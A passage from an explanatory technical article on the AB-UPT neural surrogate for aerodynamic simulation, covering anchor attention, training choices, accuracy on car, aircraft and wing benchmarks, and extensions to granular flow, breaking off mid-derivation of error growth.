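The product $QK^\top$ contains a score for every pair of points, which determines how much the information at one point matters to the other. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each token then receives the average of all the values, weighted by its row of weights. After this attention step, a small network processes each token separately. The two steps form a block, and AB-UPT has twelve blocks in a row.

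Each token has a score for every token, including itself, so $N$ tokens need $N^2$ scores. A thousand tokens need a million scores, and two thousand need four million. Mistral says the car problem has 9 million surface cells and 140 million volume cells. Treating each cell as a token would require $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ scores in every block.

With lists of 192 numbers, computing and applying one score takes about 768 additions and multiplications, so twelve blocks would need around $2 \times 10^{20}$. An ordinary transformer working on the whole mesh would therefore need about 700 times as many operations as the solver run in Ashton, Brandstetter and Mishra's example, which takes 280 quadrillion operations on a mesh with more than three times as many cells.

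### From UPT to AB-UPT

Brandstetter's group in Linz first reduced this computation by compressing the flow. Most researchers at the time used one kind of network for simulations on a mesh and another for simulations of moving particles. The Universal Physics Transformer (UPT), which Alkin and colleagues presented in February 2024, treats both as a cloud of points. It consists of an encoder, an approximator and a decoder.

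The encoder picks some of the points at random as supernodes, and each supernode collects information from the points within a fixed radius. Random selection puts more supernodes where the mesh is finer, which is usually where the flow is complicated. Attention then condenses the supernodes into a small, fixed number of tokens that describe the flow as a whole. The approximator, a transformer, advances these tokens through time. To predict the flow at any point, whether or not it belongs to the original mesh, the decoder turns the point's coordinates into a query and applies attention to the condensed tokens.

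In one experiment, Alkin and colleagues simulated flow through a pipe with up to four round obstacles, on meshes of up to 59,000 points. UPT reduced each mesh to 2,048 supernodes and then to 512 tokens. Attention among 512 tokens involves 262,000 pairs, compared with 3.5 billion among all the points in the largest mesh. *Learnable Splines for Unstructured Neural Operators* (2026) describes the amount of computation as growing with the complexity of the solution rather than the density of the mesh.

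The shape of a car is much simpler than the airflow around it. Bleeker, Dorfer and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *NeuralCFD* that 27 design parameters can specify a wide range of conventional cars, whereas the mesh for one of them may have hundreds of millions of cells. Their Geometry-preserving Universal Physics Transformer (GP-UPT), published in February 2025, therefore has one part that encodes the shape and another that predicts the fields, and developers can enlarge each separately. Every encoder block uses the original supernodes again, so that details of the shape are not lost between layers. GP-UPT has no approximator, because the averaged flow does not change over time.

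With this separation, the points describing the shape can also differ from the points where the network makes predictions. GP-UPT could therefore learn from both low-accuracy and accurate simulations, even though the two use different meshes.

AB-UPT replaced GP-UPT in the June 2025 revision of the same paper, which is probably why Mistral's research list dates AB-UPT to February. Bleeker and colleagues developed AB-UPT by changing UPT one part at a time and testing each change on AhmedML, a dataset of 500 variants of a simplified car body. UPT predicted vorticity poorly because nearly all of its layers were in the encoder, leaving a single layer to reconstruct the details. Enlarging the decoder reduced the vorticity error, and removing the encoder and letting all the sampled points attend to one another reduced it further, from 37% to 7% in total. But the resulting model was an ordinary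 transformer that needed the usual amount of computation and could no longer predict each point independently. The remaining changes restored UPT's efficiency and independent predictions without losing the accuracy.

### Branches, anchors and queries

AB-UPT stands for Anchored-Branched Universal Physics Transformer. Its three branches handle the car's geometry, the flow at the car's surface and the flow in the surrounding air.

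The geometry branch samples about 64,000 points from the car body, less than 1% of the number in the solver's surface mesh, and gathers them into 16,384 supernodes. The supernodes exchange information in one attention block, so each resulting token combines the shape of a small area with that of the whole car. Bleeker and colleagues found that doubling the number of points did not improve the predictions. Removing the branch raised the loss on test cars by only 3.5%, so it adds fairly little accuracy. It is useful mainly because it can describe the car without the solver's mesh.

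The surface and volume branches each use a sample of anchor points. The standard set-up for DrivAerML draws 16,384 anchors on the surface and 16,384 in the air at random from the solver's mesh, or roughly one for every 550 surface cells and one for every 8,500 volume cells. Each branch has its own small network that converts coordinates into tokens, so the tokens mark whether a point lies on the bodywork or in the air. The distinction also matters in the solver, because air touching a stationary surface has zero velocity, while air further out moves freely.

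The anchors then pass through the twelve blocks. In the first, every anchor attends to the geometry tokens, which gives it information about the car's shape. The next four blocks alternate between attention within a branch and attention across branches, in which surface anchors attend to volume anchors and vice versa. This allows information about the wake to affect the predicted pressure on the boot lid, and the shape of the boot lid to affect the predicted wake. In the last seven blocks, each branch uses its own parameters to process its own fields. A final layer converts each token into the four surface quantities or the seven volume quantities.

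Splitting the points also reduces computation, because two separate groups of 16,384 tokens have half as many pairs as one group of 32,768. Attention across the branches adds no computation because it replaces attention within them in some blocks.

All the other points are query points. They go through the same blocks with the same parameters, but attend only to the anchors. If $Z$ stands for all $N$ tokens and $A$ for the $M$ anchors among them, attention becomes

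$$\operatorname{AnchorAttention}(Z, A) = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q(Z)\,K(A)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V(A)$$

The table of scores now has $N \times M$ entries instead of $N \times N$. No point attends to a query point, so an engineer can add or remove query points without changing any other prediction.

The query calculation evidently improves on local interpolation by using more distant anchors and learned processing. When Bleeker and colleagues replaced it with a weighted average of the three nearest anchors, the average squared error on AhmedML became about ten times as large for velocity and two and a half times as large for surface pressure.

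Predictions for the same car differ slightly when they use different random anchors. Bleeker and colleagues averaged their test scores over ten runs to reduce this noise.

The solver needs 140 million cells because it estimates how quickly the flow changes from the differences between neighbouring cells, and a coarse mesh makes those estimates inaccurate or the whole calculation unstable. The network needs far fewer anchors because it has learned from examples how the fields relate to the shape, and can predict them from a sparse sample. In tests on DrivAerML, doubling the number of anchors from 4,000 to 8,000 reduced the loss on test cars by 8%, but going from 32,000 to 64,000 reduced it by only 2%. With 131,000 anchors the network began to overfit, fitting the training cars more closely and new cars less well.

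### Counting the pairs

Anchors reduce the number of pairs of points for which one block has to compute a score. The table shows the number of pairs for the sizes given earlier.

| Calculation | Number of pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Whole mesh, ordinary attention | $(149 \text{ million})^2$ | $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ |
| Whole mesh, with anchors | 149 million × 16,384 | $2.4 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Surface only, with anchors | 9 million × 16,384 | $1.5 \times 10^{11}$ |
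| Training, anchors only | $2 \times 16{,}384^2$ | $5.4 \times 10^{8}$ |

Anchors reduce the number of pairs for the whole mesh by a factor of about 9,000. A surface point attends to 16,384 anchors in every block, whether they belong to its own branch or the other one. Doubling the mesh would therefore double the computation, whereas ordinary attention would quadruple it. During training, computation still grows with the square of the number of anchors, and Bleeker and colleagues acknowledged that a problem requiring very many of them would need a more efficient form of attention.

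Anchors also solve the memory problem. Since query points do not interact with each other, the network can process them in batches and keep only the anchors and the current batch in the GPU's memory. A larger mesh takes more batches but no more memory, so AB-UPT can make predictions for all 149 million cells on a single GPU.

Other researchers have kept all the points and reduced the computation that attention requires. Transolver, one of the main models AB-UPT was tested against, sorts the points into groups and computes attention between the groups, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of points. But it still has to process the entire mesh at once. Bleeker and colleagues estimated from the published requirements of its successor, Transolver++, that a mesh of 140 million cells would take about 256 GPUs. They also found that full attention on a small sample gave better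 predictions than Transolver did with many more points.

Few engineers need all 149 million predictions. The drag coefficient depends only on the surface, where pressure and friction add up to the total force $\mathbf{F}$ on the car:

$$\mathbf{F} = \int_S \boldsymbol{\tau}_w \, dS \;-\; \int_S (p_s - p_\infty)\,\mathbf{n} \, dS, \qquad C_d = \frac{\mathbf{F}\cdot\mathbf{e}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\, v^2 A}$$

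In these formulas, $p_\infty$ is the pressure far from the car, $\mathbf{n}$ the direction perpendicular to the surface, $\mathbf{e}$ the direction of the wind, $\rho$ the density of the air, $v$ the wind speed and $A$ a reference area. AB-UPT predicts $p_s$ and $\boldsymbol{\tau}_w$ at the surface points, and a short program adds them up to get $C_d$. The solver has to compute the flow in the whole volume to get these surface values, whereas AB-UPT needs only the surface and the 16,384 volume anchors. The number of pairs is then about 6% of the total for the whole mesh.

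### Training

Bleeker and colleagues trained AB-UPT on 400 of the DrivAerML cars and kept the rest for validation and testing. The network processed one car at a time and went through the whole training set 500 times, with new random anchors each time. Over all 500 passes, it trained on at most 8.2 million of any one car's 140 million volume cells, or about 6%. Changing the anchors makes it harder for the network to memorize the training cars, which is a risk with so few.

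During training, the developers usually computed the loss only at the anchors, although in use most predictions are made at query points. In a test on DrivAerML, the loss was 0.37% higher at query points than at anchors. Including query points in training removed the difference but made each training step take about 70% longer, so the developers left them out where they could.

Some fields have much larger values than others, and without correction they would dominate the loss. The developers therefore rescaled the quantities to have similar spreads and compressed the vorticity values with a logarithm. In the October 2025 report, Alkin and colleagues replaced the squared error with the absolute error, which gives less weight to a few very large mistakes. They also gave the surface and volume branches separate parameters throughout. This roughly doubled the size of the network without adding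 computation, because each point still passes through only one set of parameters.

Two networks with the same architecture can perform quite differently after different training. In *CarBench*, Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues (2025) compared how well eleven models from several research groups predict surface pressure. AB-UPT came first with parameters from its developers, but fell behind Transolver when Elrefaie's team trained AB-UPT from scratch on the benchmark's training cars.

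### Predicting without a simulation mesh

A solver cannot start without a mesh because it stores and corrects its solution in the mesh's cells. AB-UPT works with the coordinates of points, which do not have to form connected cells. Its geometry points, anchors and query points can also come from different sources, so an engineer can sample geometry points from the CAD surface, spread anchors evenly through the space around the car and request predictions wherever they are useful.

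However, the network has to be trained for this. In the October report's aircraft simulations, the solver repeatedly refined the mesh around sharp features of the flow, such as shock waves, so the positions of the mesh points contained information about the solution that nobody has for a new design. When Alkin and colleagues trained AB-UPT on these points and then gave it an ordinary, evenly spaced mesh of an aircraft's surface, its predictions of drag and lift became much worse.

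The developers corrected this by changing where the training points came from. They took the geometry points and surface anchors from the evenly spaced mesh, and the volume anchors from a regular grid. The solver's results do not cover these positions, so the developers could not compute the loss at the anchors. They computed it at the solver's mesh points instead, which they used as query points. Query points do not influence the anchors, so the network learned to represent the flow without relying on the solver's mesh, and the predicted forces were accurate again.

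Bleeker and colleagues had tried the same method on cars from the DrivAerML dataset. The errors in pressure and velocity rose only slightly, but the error in vorticity more than doubled. They considered the overall loss of accuracy fairly small, which is reasonable for an engineer interested in drag but less so for one studying the structure of the wake. They noted that a numerical solver would fail to reach a solution on such an evenly spaced mesh, or would give an unrealistic one.

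Engineers therefore need to mesh only the designs used to create the training data. To calculate drag on a new design, they still need a description of its surface, because the formula for $\mathbf{F}$ requires the area and direction of each small piece. The triangles of an ordinary CAD export provide both.

### Making vorticity consistent with velocity

AB-UPT normally learns vorticity in the same way as the other fields, by imitating the solver's values. But vorticity follows from velocity. It is the curl of the velocity field, which combines the rates at which each component changes in the other directions:

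$$\boldsymbol{\omega} = \nabla \times \mathbf{v} = \begin{pmatrix} \partial v_3/\partial x_2 - \partial v_2/\partial x_3 \\ \partial v_1/\partial x_3 - \partial v_3/\partial x_1 \\ \partial v_2/\partial x_1 - \partial v_1/\partial x_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The divergence of a curl, which measures how much of it flows out of a point, is always zero. Writing out the terms shows why:

$$\nabla \cdot (\nabla \times \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\partial^2 v_3}{\partial x_1 \partial x_2} - \frac{\partial^2 v_2}{\partial x_1 \partial x_3} + \frac{\partial^2 v_1}{\partial x_2 \partial x_3} - \frac{\partial^2 v_3}{\partial x_2 \partial x_1} + \frac{\partial^2 v_2}{\partial x_3 \partial x_1} - \frac{\partial^2 v_1}{\partial x_3 \partial x_2} = 0$$

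The order of differentiation does not matter in a smooth field, so the six terms cancel in pairs. Physically, this means that a line following the axis of rotation through the air cannot begin or end within the flow.

A network that predicts the three components of vorticity separately can break this rule. Bleeker and colleagues therefore built a version of AB-UPT that calculates vorticity from its own velocity prediction. It estimates each derivative from two predictions a small distance $\delta$ on either side of the point:

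$$\frac{\partial \hat{v}_i}{\partial x_j}(\mathbf{x}) \approx \frac{\hat{v}_i(\mathbf{x} + \delta\,\mathbf{e}_j) - \hat{v}_i(\mathbf{x} - \delta\,\mathbf{e}_j)}{2\delta}$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_j$ is a step of length one in direction $j$. The method needs six extra predictions per point, two for each direction. It requires the prediction at each query point to be independent of the other query points. In an ordinary transformer, shifting one point would change the predictions at all the others, so the outputs would not form a single field with well-defined derivatives.

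The resulting vorticity has exactly zero divergence by construction if the divergence is calculated with the same finite differences. Otherwise a small error remains, which shrinks with the square of $\delta$. The new version was about as accurate as the one that predicted vorticity directly, whose divergence was far from zero.

This guarantee covers only a small part of the physics. The identity holds for any smooth velocity field, even a wrong one, so it does not ensure that the predicted velocity conserves mass, which would require $\operatorname{div} \mathbf{v} = 0$, or that the air obeys Newton's second law.

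### Learning from data or from equations

Physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) use the governing equations directly in training. For a steady flow with no outside forces, their loss could take this form:

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \lambda_1 \left\lVert \rho\,(\hat{\mathbf{v}}\cdot\nabla)\hat{\mathbf{v}} + \nabla \hat{p} - \mu\,\Delta\hat{\mathbf{v}} \right\rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \left( \operatorname{div} \hat{\mathbf{v}} \right)^2$$

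The second and third terms measure how much the prediction violates Newton's second law and the conservation of mass, averaged over many points. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ determine how much these violations count. With additional terms for the boundary conditions, such a network can in principle learn a flow without any solver results. AB-UPT's loss contains only $L_{\text{data}}$.

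Equations in the loss are a soft constraint. Training reduces violations of the equations, but some may remain if they allow a smaller error elsewhere. The curl calculation in AB-UPT imposes a hard constraint, which holds whatever values the network's parameters take. Bleeker and colleagues also noted that training with equation terms is difficult and often needs more elaborate optimization methods.

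The two approaches differ in where the computing goes. A PINN in its basic form represents the solution to one problem, so a new car body means training again. AB-UPT needs solver runs to learn from, 400 in the case of the DrivAerML cars, but it can then process a new body in a single pass. That suits a manufacturer that compares many similar designs and has an archive of past simulations. For a one-off design with no such archive, the solver runs needed for training would cost far more than simulating the design itself, even if a few dozen were enough. (In the October 2025 report, Alkin and colleagues still predicted the lift of aircraft accurately after training on only 56 simulations.)

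Turbulence is another reason to learn from data. The fields in the training set are averages over time, and the average of a turbulent flow does not satisfy the momentum equation in the loss above. That equation contains products of velocities, and the average of a product of fluctuating velocities generally differs from the product of their averages. The difference is the effect of the eddies on the mean flow, which fast solvers estimate with a statistical model. An equation-based loss would need a similar estimate, whose errors would carry over to the network. AB-UPT avoids this by learning from simulations that computed the larger eddies. The equation for conservation of mass contains no such products, so it also holds for the average flow. Developers could add it to the loss without a turbulence model.

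A solver tracks the imbalance of mass and momentum in its solution, which has to shrink almost to zero before a run ends. AB-UPT learns only from data, so its single pass doesn't include this check. It can therefore return a smooth, plausible pressure field that violates conservation of momentum, and the engineer would get no warning.

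## How accurate are the aerodynamic predictions?

In tests on aircraft and racing-car wings, AB-UPT typically predicted total drag and lift to within 1% or 2% of the solver's values. Its predictions at individual points were less accurate, with errors of several per cent for most fields and 35% for the vorticity around a car. The tests used designs similar to the training examples and compared the predictions with a solver's results, not wind-tunnel measurements.

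### Errors at points and errors in total force

Researchers score a predicted field by comparing it with the solver's field at many points. If $y_i$ is the solver's value at point $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is the network's, the two usual measures are

$$E_1 = \frac{\sum_i |\hat{y}_i - y_i|}{\sum_i |y_i|}, \qquad E_2 = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

The first measure divides the average size of the error by the average size of the quantity. The second squares the errors, so a few large errors count for more. A network that predicted zero everywhere would have a 100% error on both.

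Drag, on the other hand, is a single number, the total of the pressure and friction forces along the wind. Lift is the corresponding total perpendicular to the wind. Let $\Delta p$ and $\Delta\boldsymbol{\tau}$ be the network's errors in pressure and shear stress at each point. With $\mathbf{e}$ again the wind direction and $\mathbf{n}$ the direction perpendicular to the surface, the error in drag is

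$$\Delta D = \int_S \left[ \Delta\boldsymbol{\tau} \cdot \mathbf{e} - \Delta p\, \mathbf{n}\cdot\mathbf{e} \right] dS$$

Errors of opposite sign therefore cancel. Suppose the network predicts a pressure 10 pascals (Pa) too high on one square metre of a car's tail and 10 Pa too low on another. The predicted drag is still correct, even though the pressure is wrong everywhere on the tail. If the prediction is 10 Pa too low on both, the predicted drag is 20 newtons too high. That is about 5% of the total drag at 30 metres per second for a car whose drag coefficient times reference area is 0.7 square metres.

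Field error measures usually weight every mesh point equally, while the drag integral weights each point by the area it represents. Errors in the thousands of tiny cells around a door mirror can therefore raise the field error but barely affect the drag. A model that predicts drag well can still produce a poor pressure map, which designers need to find out where the drag comes from.

### Tests on cars

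In *AB-UPT*, Bleeker and colleagues trained their model and several rivals on the same 400 DrivAerML saloons and tested them on 50 others. The table gives some of the $E_2$ results.

| Network | Surface pressure | Velocity | Vorticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 23.3% | 28.1% | 880% |
| UPT | 7.4% | 8.7% | 90.2% |
| Transolver | 4.8% | 6.8% | 38.4% |
| Ordinary transformer | 4.4% | 6.2% | 47.9% |
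| AB-UPT | 3.8% | 5.9% | 35.1% |

AB-UPT predicted every field most accurately, though it was only modestly better than an ordinary transformer on pressure and velocity. Bleeker and colleagues also predicted pressure and friction at all nine million surface cells of each test car and summed them to calculate drag and lift coefficients, which agreed closely with the solver's.

In October 2025, Alkin and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger collection, SHIFT-SUV. The simulation company Luminary Cloud had produced it by deforming the AeroSUV, a generic sport utility vehicle, in ten ways, such as changing the height of the bonnet, the slope of the rear window or the length of the overhangs. Honda advised it on which changes to make. The solver computed the larger eddies on meshes of about 45 million cells, with turning wheels and a wind of 30 metres per second. Alkin and colleagues used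 the 1,996 full-scale simulations, half of estates and half of fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail. They randomly assigned 80% to training, 10% to validation and 10%, or about 200 cars, to the test set.

On the estate cars, the average error in surface pressure was 8.0 Pa for Transolver, 7.7 Pa for an ordinary transformer and 7.4 Pa for AB-UPT. A larger version of AB-UPT, with tokens twice as long, reduced the error to 6.5 Pa, a bigger improvement than AB-UPT's over the transformer. NVIDIA's DoMINO, which uses local neighbourhoods of points instead of attention, had an error of 43 Pa. Its error for pressure in the surrounding air was about 250 times AB-UPT's, which suggests that its settings did not suit these data.

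The larger AB-UPT had an average error ($E_1$) of about 5% for shear stress and 2.2% for velocity. Its drag and lift predictions were also close to the solver's results, except for a few estate vehicles with unusual lift.

Alkin and colleagues found that training on both body types improved the predictions for each. With the same number of training steps, the pressure error on estates fell from 8.6 Pa to 7.7 Pa when they added the fastbacks. Adding quarter-scale versions of the same cars made training unstable, which suggests that data from a different flow regime may not help.

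### What a pressure error of 0.0064% means

Alkin and colleagues also expressed the 6.47 Pa error of the larger network as a percentage, 0.0064%. That figure matches the error divided by atmospheric pressure:

$$\frac{6.47\ \text{Pa}}{101{,}325\ \text{Pa}} \approx 0.0064\%$$

Atmospheric pressure is a poor yardstick for aerodynamics because it pushes on the car from all sides. Its contributions to the force cancel exactly, since $\int_S \mathbf{n}\, dS = 0$ for any closed surface. Drag depends on how far the pressure at each point departs from that of the surrounding air. A natural scale for these departures is the dynamic pressure, which is the rise in pressure where the wind comes to a complete stop against the front of the car:

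$$q = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho v^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.225 \times 30^2 \approx 551\ \text{Pa}, \qquad \frac{6.47}{551} \approx 1.2\%$$

An error of 1.2% is still good, but it is about 180 times the published percentage. A 6.47 Pa error with the same sign across two square metres at the back of the car from the earlier example would change the drag by 13 newtons, or about 3%.

The 1.2% also can't be compared directly with the 3.8% for DrivAerML. The DrivAerML figure is calculated by squaring the errors and dividing by the actual pressure differences, which are smaller than the dynamic pressure over much of a car.

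### Tests on aircraft and wings

The October report also covered SHIFT-Wing, a set of 1,698 aircraft simulations from Luminary Cloud. Each simulates a variant of NASA's Common Research Model, a generic airliner, reduced to a fuselage and wings. Seven parameters change the shape, and the angle of attack ranges from 0° to 4°. The aircraft flies at Mach 0.5, half the speed of sound, in 1,138 simulations and at Mach 0.85 in the other 560. Alkin and colleagues trained a separate network for each speed because combining the two speeds did not improve the predictions.

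The published pressure errors are again tiny percentages of the absolute pressure. They imply an average pressure of about 23,000 Pa, which is typical at cruising altitude. For air, the dynamic pressure is 0.7 times the surrounding pressure times the square of the Mach number, so the errors can be expressed relative to dynamic pressure, as before.

| Simulations | Surface pressure error | As a share of dynamic pressure | Shear stress error | Velocity error |
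|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUV estates, 30 m/s | 6.5 Pa | 1.2% | 5.0% | 2.3% |
| Aircraft, Mach 0.5 | 5.2 Pa | 0.13% | 12.5% | 9.6% |
| Aircraft, Mach 0.85 | 17.7 Pa | 0.15% | 13.3% | 9.5% |

By this measure, AB-UPT predicted pressure far better on the aircraft than on the cars. Pressure on a car is probably harder to predict because air breaks away behind the car, whereas it mostly follows the surface of a cruising aircraft.

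The errors in shear stress and velocity were larger on the aircraft. For shear stress, the data may be the cause, because all the networks had nearly the same error at Mach 0.5. DoMINO had a slightly lower error than the others, even though its pressure error was almost 40 times AB-UPT's. For velocity, the cause may partly be the solver's refined mesh, which has many of its points in the regions that are hardest to predict, so those regions count heavily in the average.

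Even so, AB-UPT's drag and lift were within 2% of the solver's on every test aircraft. Friction can cause a substantial part of the drag on such a streamlined body, which means many of the shear stress errors must have cancelled out in the total. An engineer could trust these networks to compare the drag of similar aircraft, but should be more careful with their maps of where friction occurs.

Emmi AI then built a much larger dataset of roughly 30,000 wing simulations, which it also used for *NeuralWing*. Paischer, Cotteleer and colleagues (2025) presented these three-dimensional wings in *Going with the Speed of Sound* as data for the transonic regime, in which an aircraft flies slower than sound but some of the air above its wing can move faster than sound. That air usually slows down again through a shock wave, across which the pressure jumps. In a related paper of nearly the same name,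 Cotteleer, Kurle and colleagues explained that existing aerospace datasets often contain only two-dimensional wing sections, which cannot show the vortices that form at wing tips.

The simulations vary the wing's span, sweep, taper and chord (its front-to-back length) at the root. *FSAN* (2026), which introduces a newer network and uses the same data, gives speeds from Mach 0.43 to 0.87 and angles of attack from −10° to 10°. Paischer and colleagues tested AB-UPT, Transolver and other networks on shapes and flow conditions outside the training distribution. They reported that AB-UPT performed strongly and could approximate the drag–lift Pareto front for unseen wings. This front is the set of designs whose lift cannot increase without more drag, so it shows engineers the available compromises.

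This is a harder test than a random split, but none of the four measurements that vary describes the profile of the wing's cross-section. *SuperWing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a similar collection of 28,856 simulations of 4,239 wings, also varies the profile and twist along the wing. *Cross-Domain Pretraining for Steady-State Neural CFD Surrogates* (2026) counts 56 design variables per wing in it. Yang and colleagues trained two transformers on the collection and reported an average error of 2.5 drag counts, or 0.00025 in the drag coefficient, which would be 1% for an aircraft with a coefficient of 0.025. The networks also generalised well to two established research models, NASA's and the German DLR-F6, without training on them. More varied shapes may therefore help more than additional simulations of similar ones.

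### Independent comparisons

Emmi AI's researchers ran all the AB-UPT tests described so far and trained the competing networks themselves. Two outside groups have since made their own comparisons.

For CarBench, Elrefaie and colleagues at MIT and the Toyota Research Institute tested models on 1,154 cars from DrivAerNet++. They did not score drag or lift. The top-ranked model, AB-UPT, had a surface pressure error ($E_2$) of 13.6% with its developers' parameters. An enlarged Transolver had an error of 14.6% and did worse than AB-UPT on about 89% of the cars.

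The AB-UPT that Elrefaie's team trained from scratch had an error of 15.4%, slightly higher than the standard Transolver's 15.0%. The two had the same average squared error over all points, and AB-UPT had a slightly smaller average absolute error. The benchmark used one training run per network, and a repeat run of Transolver changed its squared error by about 2%, so differences this small do not show which design is better.

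The 13.6% error is much higher than the 3.8% on DrivAerML. The cars in DrivAerNet++ vary more, including in their wheels and underbodies, and this version of AB-UPT used only 512 surface anchors instead of 16,384. CarBench's results also depend heavily on the choice of measure. The same predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in pressure that a network reproduces, and most of that variation comes from broad patterns that all good networks capture, such as high pressure at the nose.

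*Ground-Wing* (Cenzato, Karch et al., 2026) covers a different problem, the front wing of an endurance racing car. The wing pushes the car down with a force that depends strongly on the narrow gap between wing and road. Researchers from BMW, RWTH Aachen University and NVIDIA simulated 194 wings at up to four heights each, for 770 cases in total. They kept all the heights of a given wing in the same group, so no test wing appeared in the training data. They trained the networks on 138 wings, and the table gives the average errors on 18 others.

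| Network | Lift error | Drag error |
|---|---|---|
| AB-UPT | 0.85% | 0.89% |
| GeoTransolver | 2.33% | 3.15% |
| AeroJEPA | 2.83% | 4.38% |
| GAOT | 5.62% | 7.48% |
| DoMINO | 7.05% | 6.24% |
| X-MeshGraphNet | 8.87% | 13.80% |

AB-UPT also had the lowest field errors, so its advantage did not come from errors that happened to cancel. Its surface pressure error was 2.6%, compared with 4.4% for GeoTransolver, a successor to Transolver. The result is more convincing because NVIDIA developed three of the five competing networks. However, Cenzato and colleagues kept each network's published learning rate and number of training passes, which may have suited some networks better than others.

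In late 2026, AB-UPT was still among the most accurate published networks for aerodynamics, ahead of several newer designs. Its lead was large on the racing wings, where the networks had few training examples, and small or absent on CarBench, which provided more than 5,800 training cars.

### Similar designs and new ones

A random split tests how well the network interpolates. The roughly 200 test cars in SHIFT-SUV vary in the same ten ways as the about 1,600 training cars, and all of them have the same wheels, tyres and suspension and face the same wind. A low error shows that the network can replace many solver runs when a carmaker is adjusting the proportions of a vehicle it has already simulated hundreds of times. This is a common and valuable task, but the test doesn't show how accurate the network would be for a van, a sports car, or the same SUV in a crosswind.

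DrivAerML is narrower still, because all its cars derive from one saloon. Its test set is also small. Elrefaie and colleagues calculated that the statistical uncertainty of an average error would be about 4.8 times as large with 50 test cars as with their 1,154.

Elrefaie and colleagues tested Transolver and Transolver++ on car body types that were missing from their training data. After training on estates and fastbacks, both models had an error of about 17% on notchbacks (saloons with a separate boot), not much worse than in the ordinary test. After training on estates and notchbacks, their error on fastbacks was 49% to 50%. The second training set was less than half the size of the first, which may explain part of the difference. AB-UPT was not tested, but it also learns only from examples, so it may have the same weakness.

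### The solver and the wind tunnel

These percentages exclude the solver's own error. Elrefaie and colleagues noted that simulations of the base cars in DrivAerNet++ came within 3% of wind tunnel measurements for the fastback and within 5% for the estate and notchback.

For SHIFT-SUV, Luminary Cloud checked its quarter-scale simulations against wind tunnel measurements of a model the same size. It then adjusted the method to simulate the full-scale cars that Alkin and colleagues used to train AB-UPT. The wind tunnel check therefore supports the general method but does not directly confirm the training data.

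On the racing wings, AB-UPT may be close to the point where matching the solver more accurately brings little benefit. Cenzato and colleagues found that their mesh of 28 million cells gave lift and drag within 1% of a mesh with 77 million cells. AB-UPT's average error is about the same size as the error that the choice of mesh alone may introduce into the solver's results.

Engineers can tolerate some of the solver's error when they only want to rank designs. If a solver overestimates the drag of every variant by 3%, the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if the error depends on the shape, for example because the solver incorrectly predicts where the air separates from a steep rear window. A network trained on those simulations could then score well on every test in this section and still rank a worse window above a better one.

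## Does the method work for grains, plasma and other physics?

Brandstetter's group has trained transformers to imitate solvers for flowing grains and fusion plasma as well as air. These results support part of Mistral's statement that the same class of model transfers across engineering domains after retraining or fine-tuning, because developers have adapted the general approach to new physics, though often with a substantially different network. The grain and plasma experiments did not test whether one trained model can handle several kinds of physics, or whether training on one kind makes another easier to learn.

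Grains and plasma also pose a problem that the car predictions avoid. AB-UPT predicts a single time-averaged flow, while these systems keep changing.

### Grains in a hopper

A hopper stores powder or pellets and releases them through an outlet at the bottom. Engineers want to know how fast it empties, how much material gets stuck and whether the oldest material leaves first. The usual solver relies on the discrete element method (DEM), which tracks every grain. For a grain $i$ with mass $m_i$ and velocity $\mathbf{v}_i$, it applies Newton's second law:

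$$m_i \frac{d\mathbf{v}_i}{dt} = m_i\,\mathbf{g} + \sum_{j} \mathbf{F}_{ij} + \mathbf{F}_i^{\text{fluid}}$$

The terms on the right are gravity, the contact forces from neighbouring grains and walls, and the force from any surrounding gas or liquid. The solver models each contact with a spring that pushes the grains apart, a damper that absorbs energy, and friction that resists sliding.

Solid grains are stiff, so collisions are very short and the solver needs tiny time steps to capture them. In the hopper simulations from Emmi AI's NeuralDEM paper, each step covered 10 microseconds, so 40 seconds of flow took four million steps, each computed for about 250,000 grains. An industrial furnace or reactor contains several orders of magnitude more grains. Engineers can model many grains as one larger parcel, but the time steps remain short.

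They also need values for the friction between grains, which they often don't know. They adjust these values until the simulation reproduces a simple experiment, such as the slope of a heap. If the material gets damp or its grain sizes change, they have to calibrate the solver again.

NeuralDEM treats the grains as a continuous material and predicts fields. This blurs the small differences in movement between neighbouring grains, so individual grains moved according to its predictions would soon overlap. The researchers therefore trained the network to directly predict the quantities engineers want. One field shows where material remains, another shows where the material now at each point started, and a third shows how long that material takes to leave. The outflow rate is calculated from the change in occupied space between two moments.

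The hopper network has 50 million parameters. Its inputs are the elapsed time, the slope of the outlet and two friction values, which largely determine the flow because it is slow and regular. The network can therefore predict the state after 30 seconds without computing the earlier states.

Emmi AI's researchers ran 1,000 simulations with different slopes and friction values, training the network on 800 and testing it on 100. The average error in emptying time was 0.19 seconds, in runs of up to 40 seconds. The error in the amount of material left behind was 0.41% of the original filling. The network also reproduced the difference between mass flow, in which the layers leave in order, and funnel flow, in which material from the top overtakes the layers below.

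In another test, the researchers replaced the friction values for individual grains with two bulk properties that a laboratory device called a shear cell can measure. The error in emptying time doubled to 0.40 seconds, but this version would spare engineers the calibration. But the shear-cell values came from simulations, so the test does not show how well the method works with measurements of a real powder.

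On the same 16 processor cores, the solver took three hours and NeuralDEM took 41 seconds. NeuralDEM was faster partly because it predicted the fields at fewer points than there were grains.

### How small errors grow

Many systems are too irregular to predict from the elapsed time alone. A network can instead predict the next state from the current one, then use its own output as the next input. Let $e_n$ be the difference between the network's state and the solver's after $n$ steps, and $\varepsilon$ the largest error the network makes in one step. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which one step of the true system magnifies a difference between two states. If both start from the same state, then

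$$e_{n+1} \le L\,e_n + \varepsilon, \qquad e_n \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1}\quad (L \ne 1)$$

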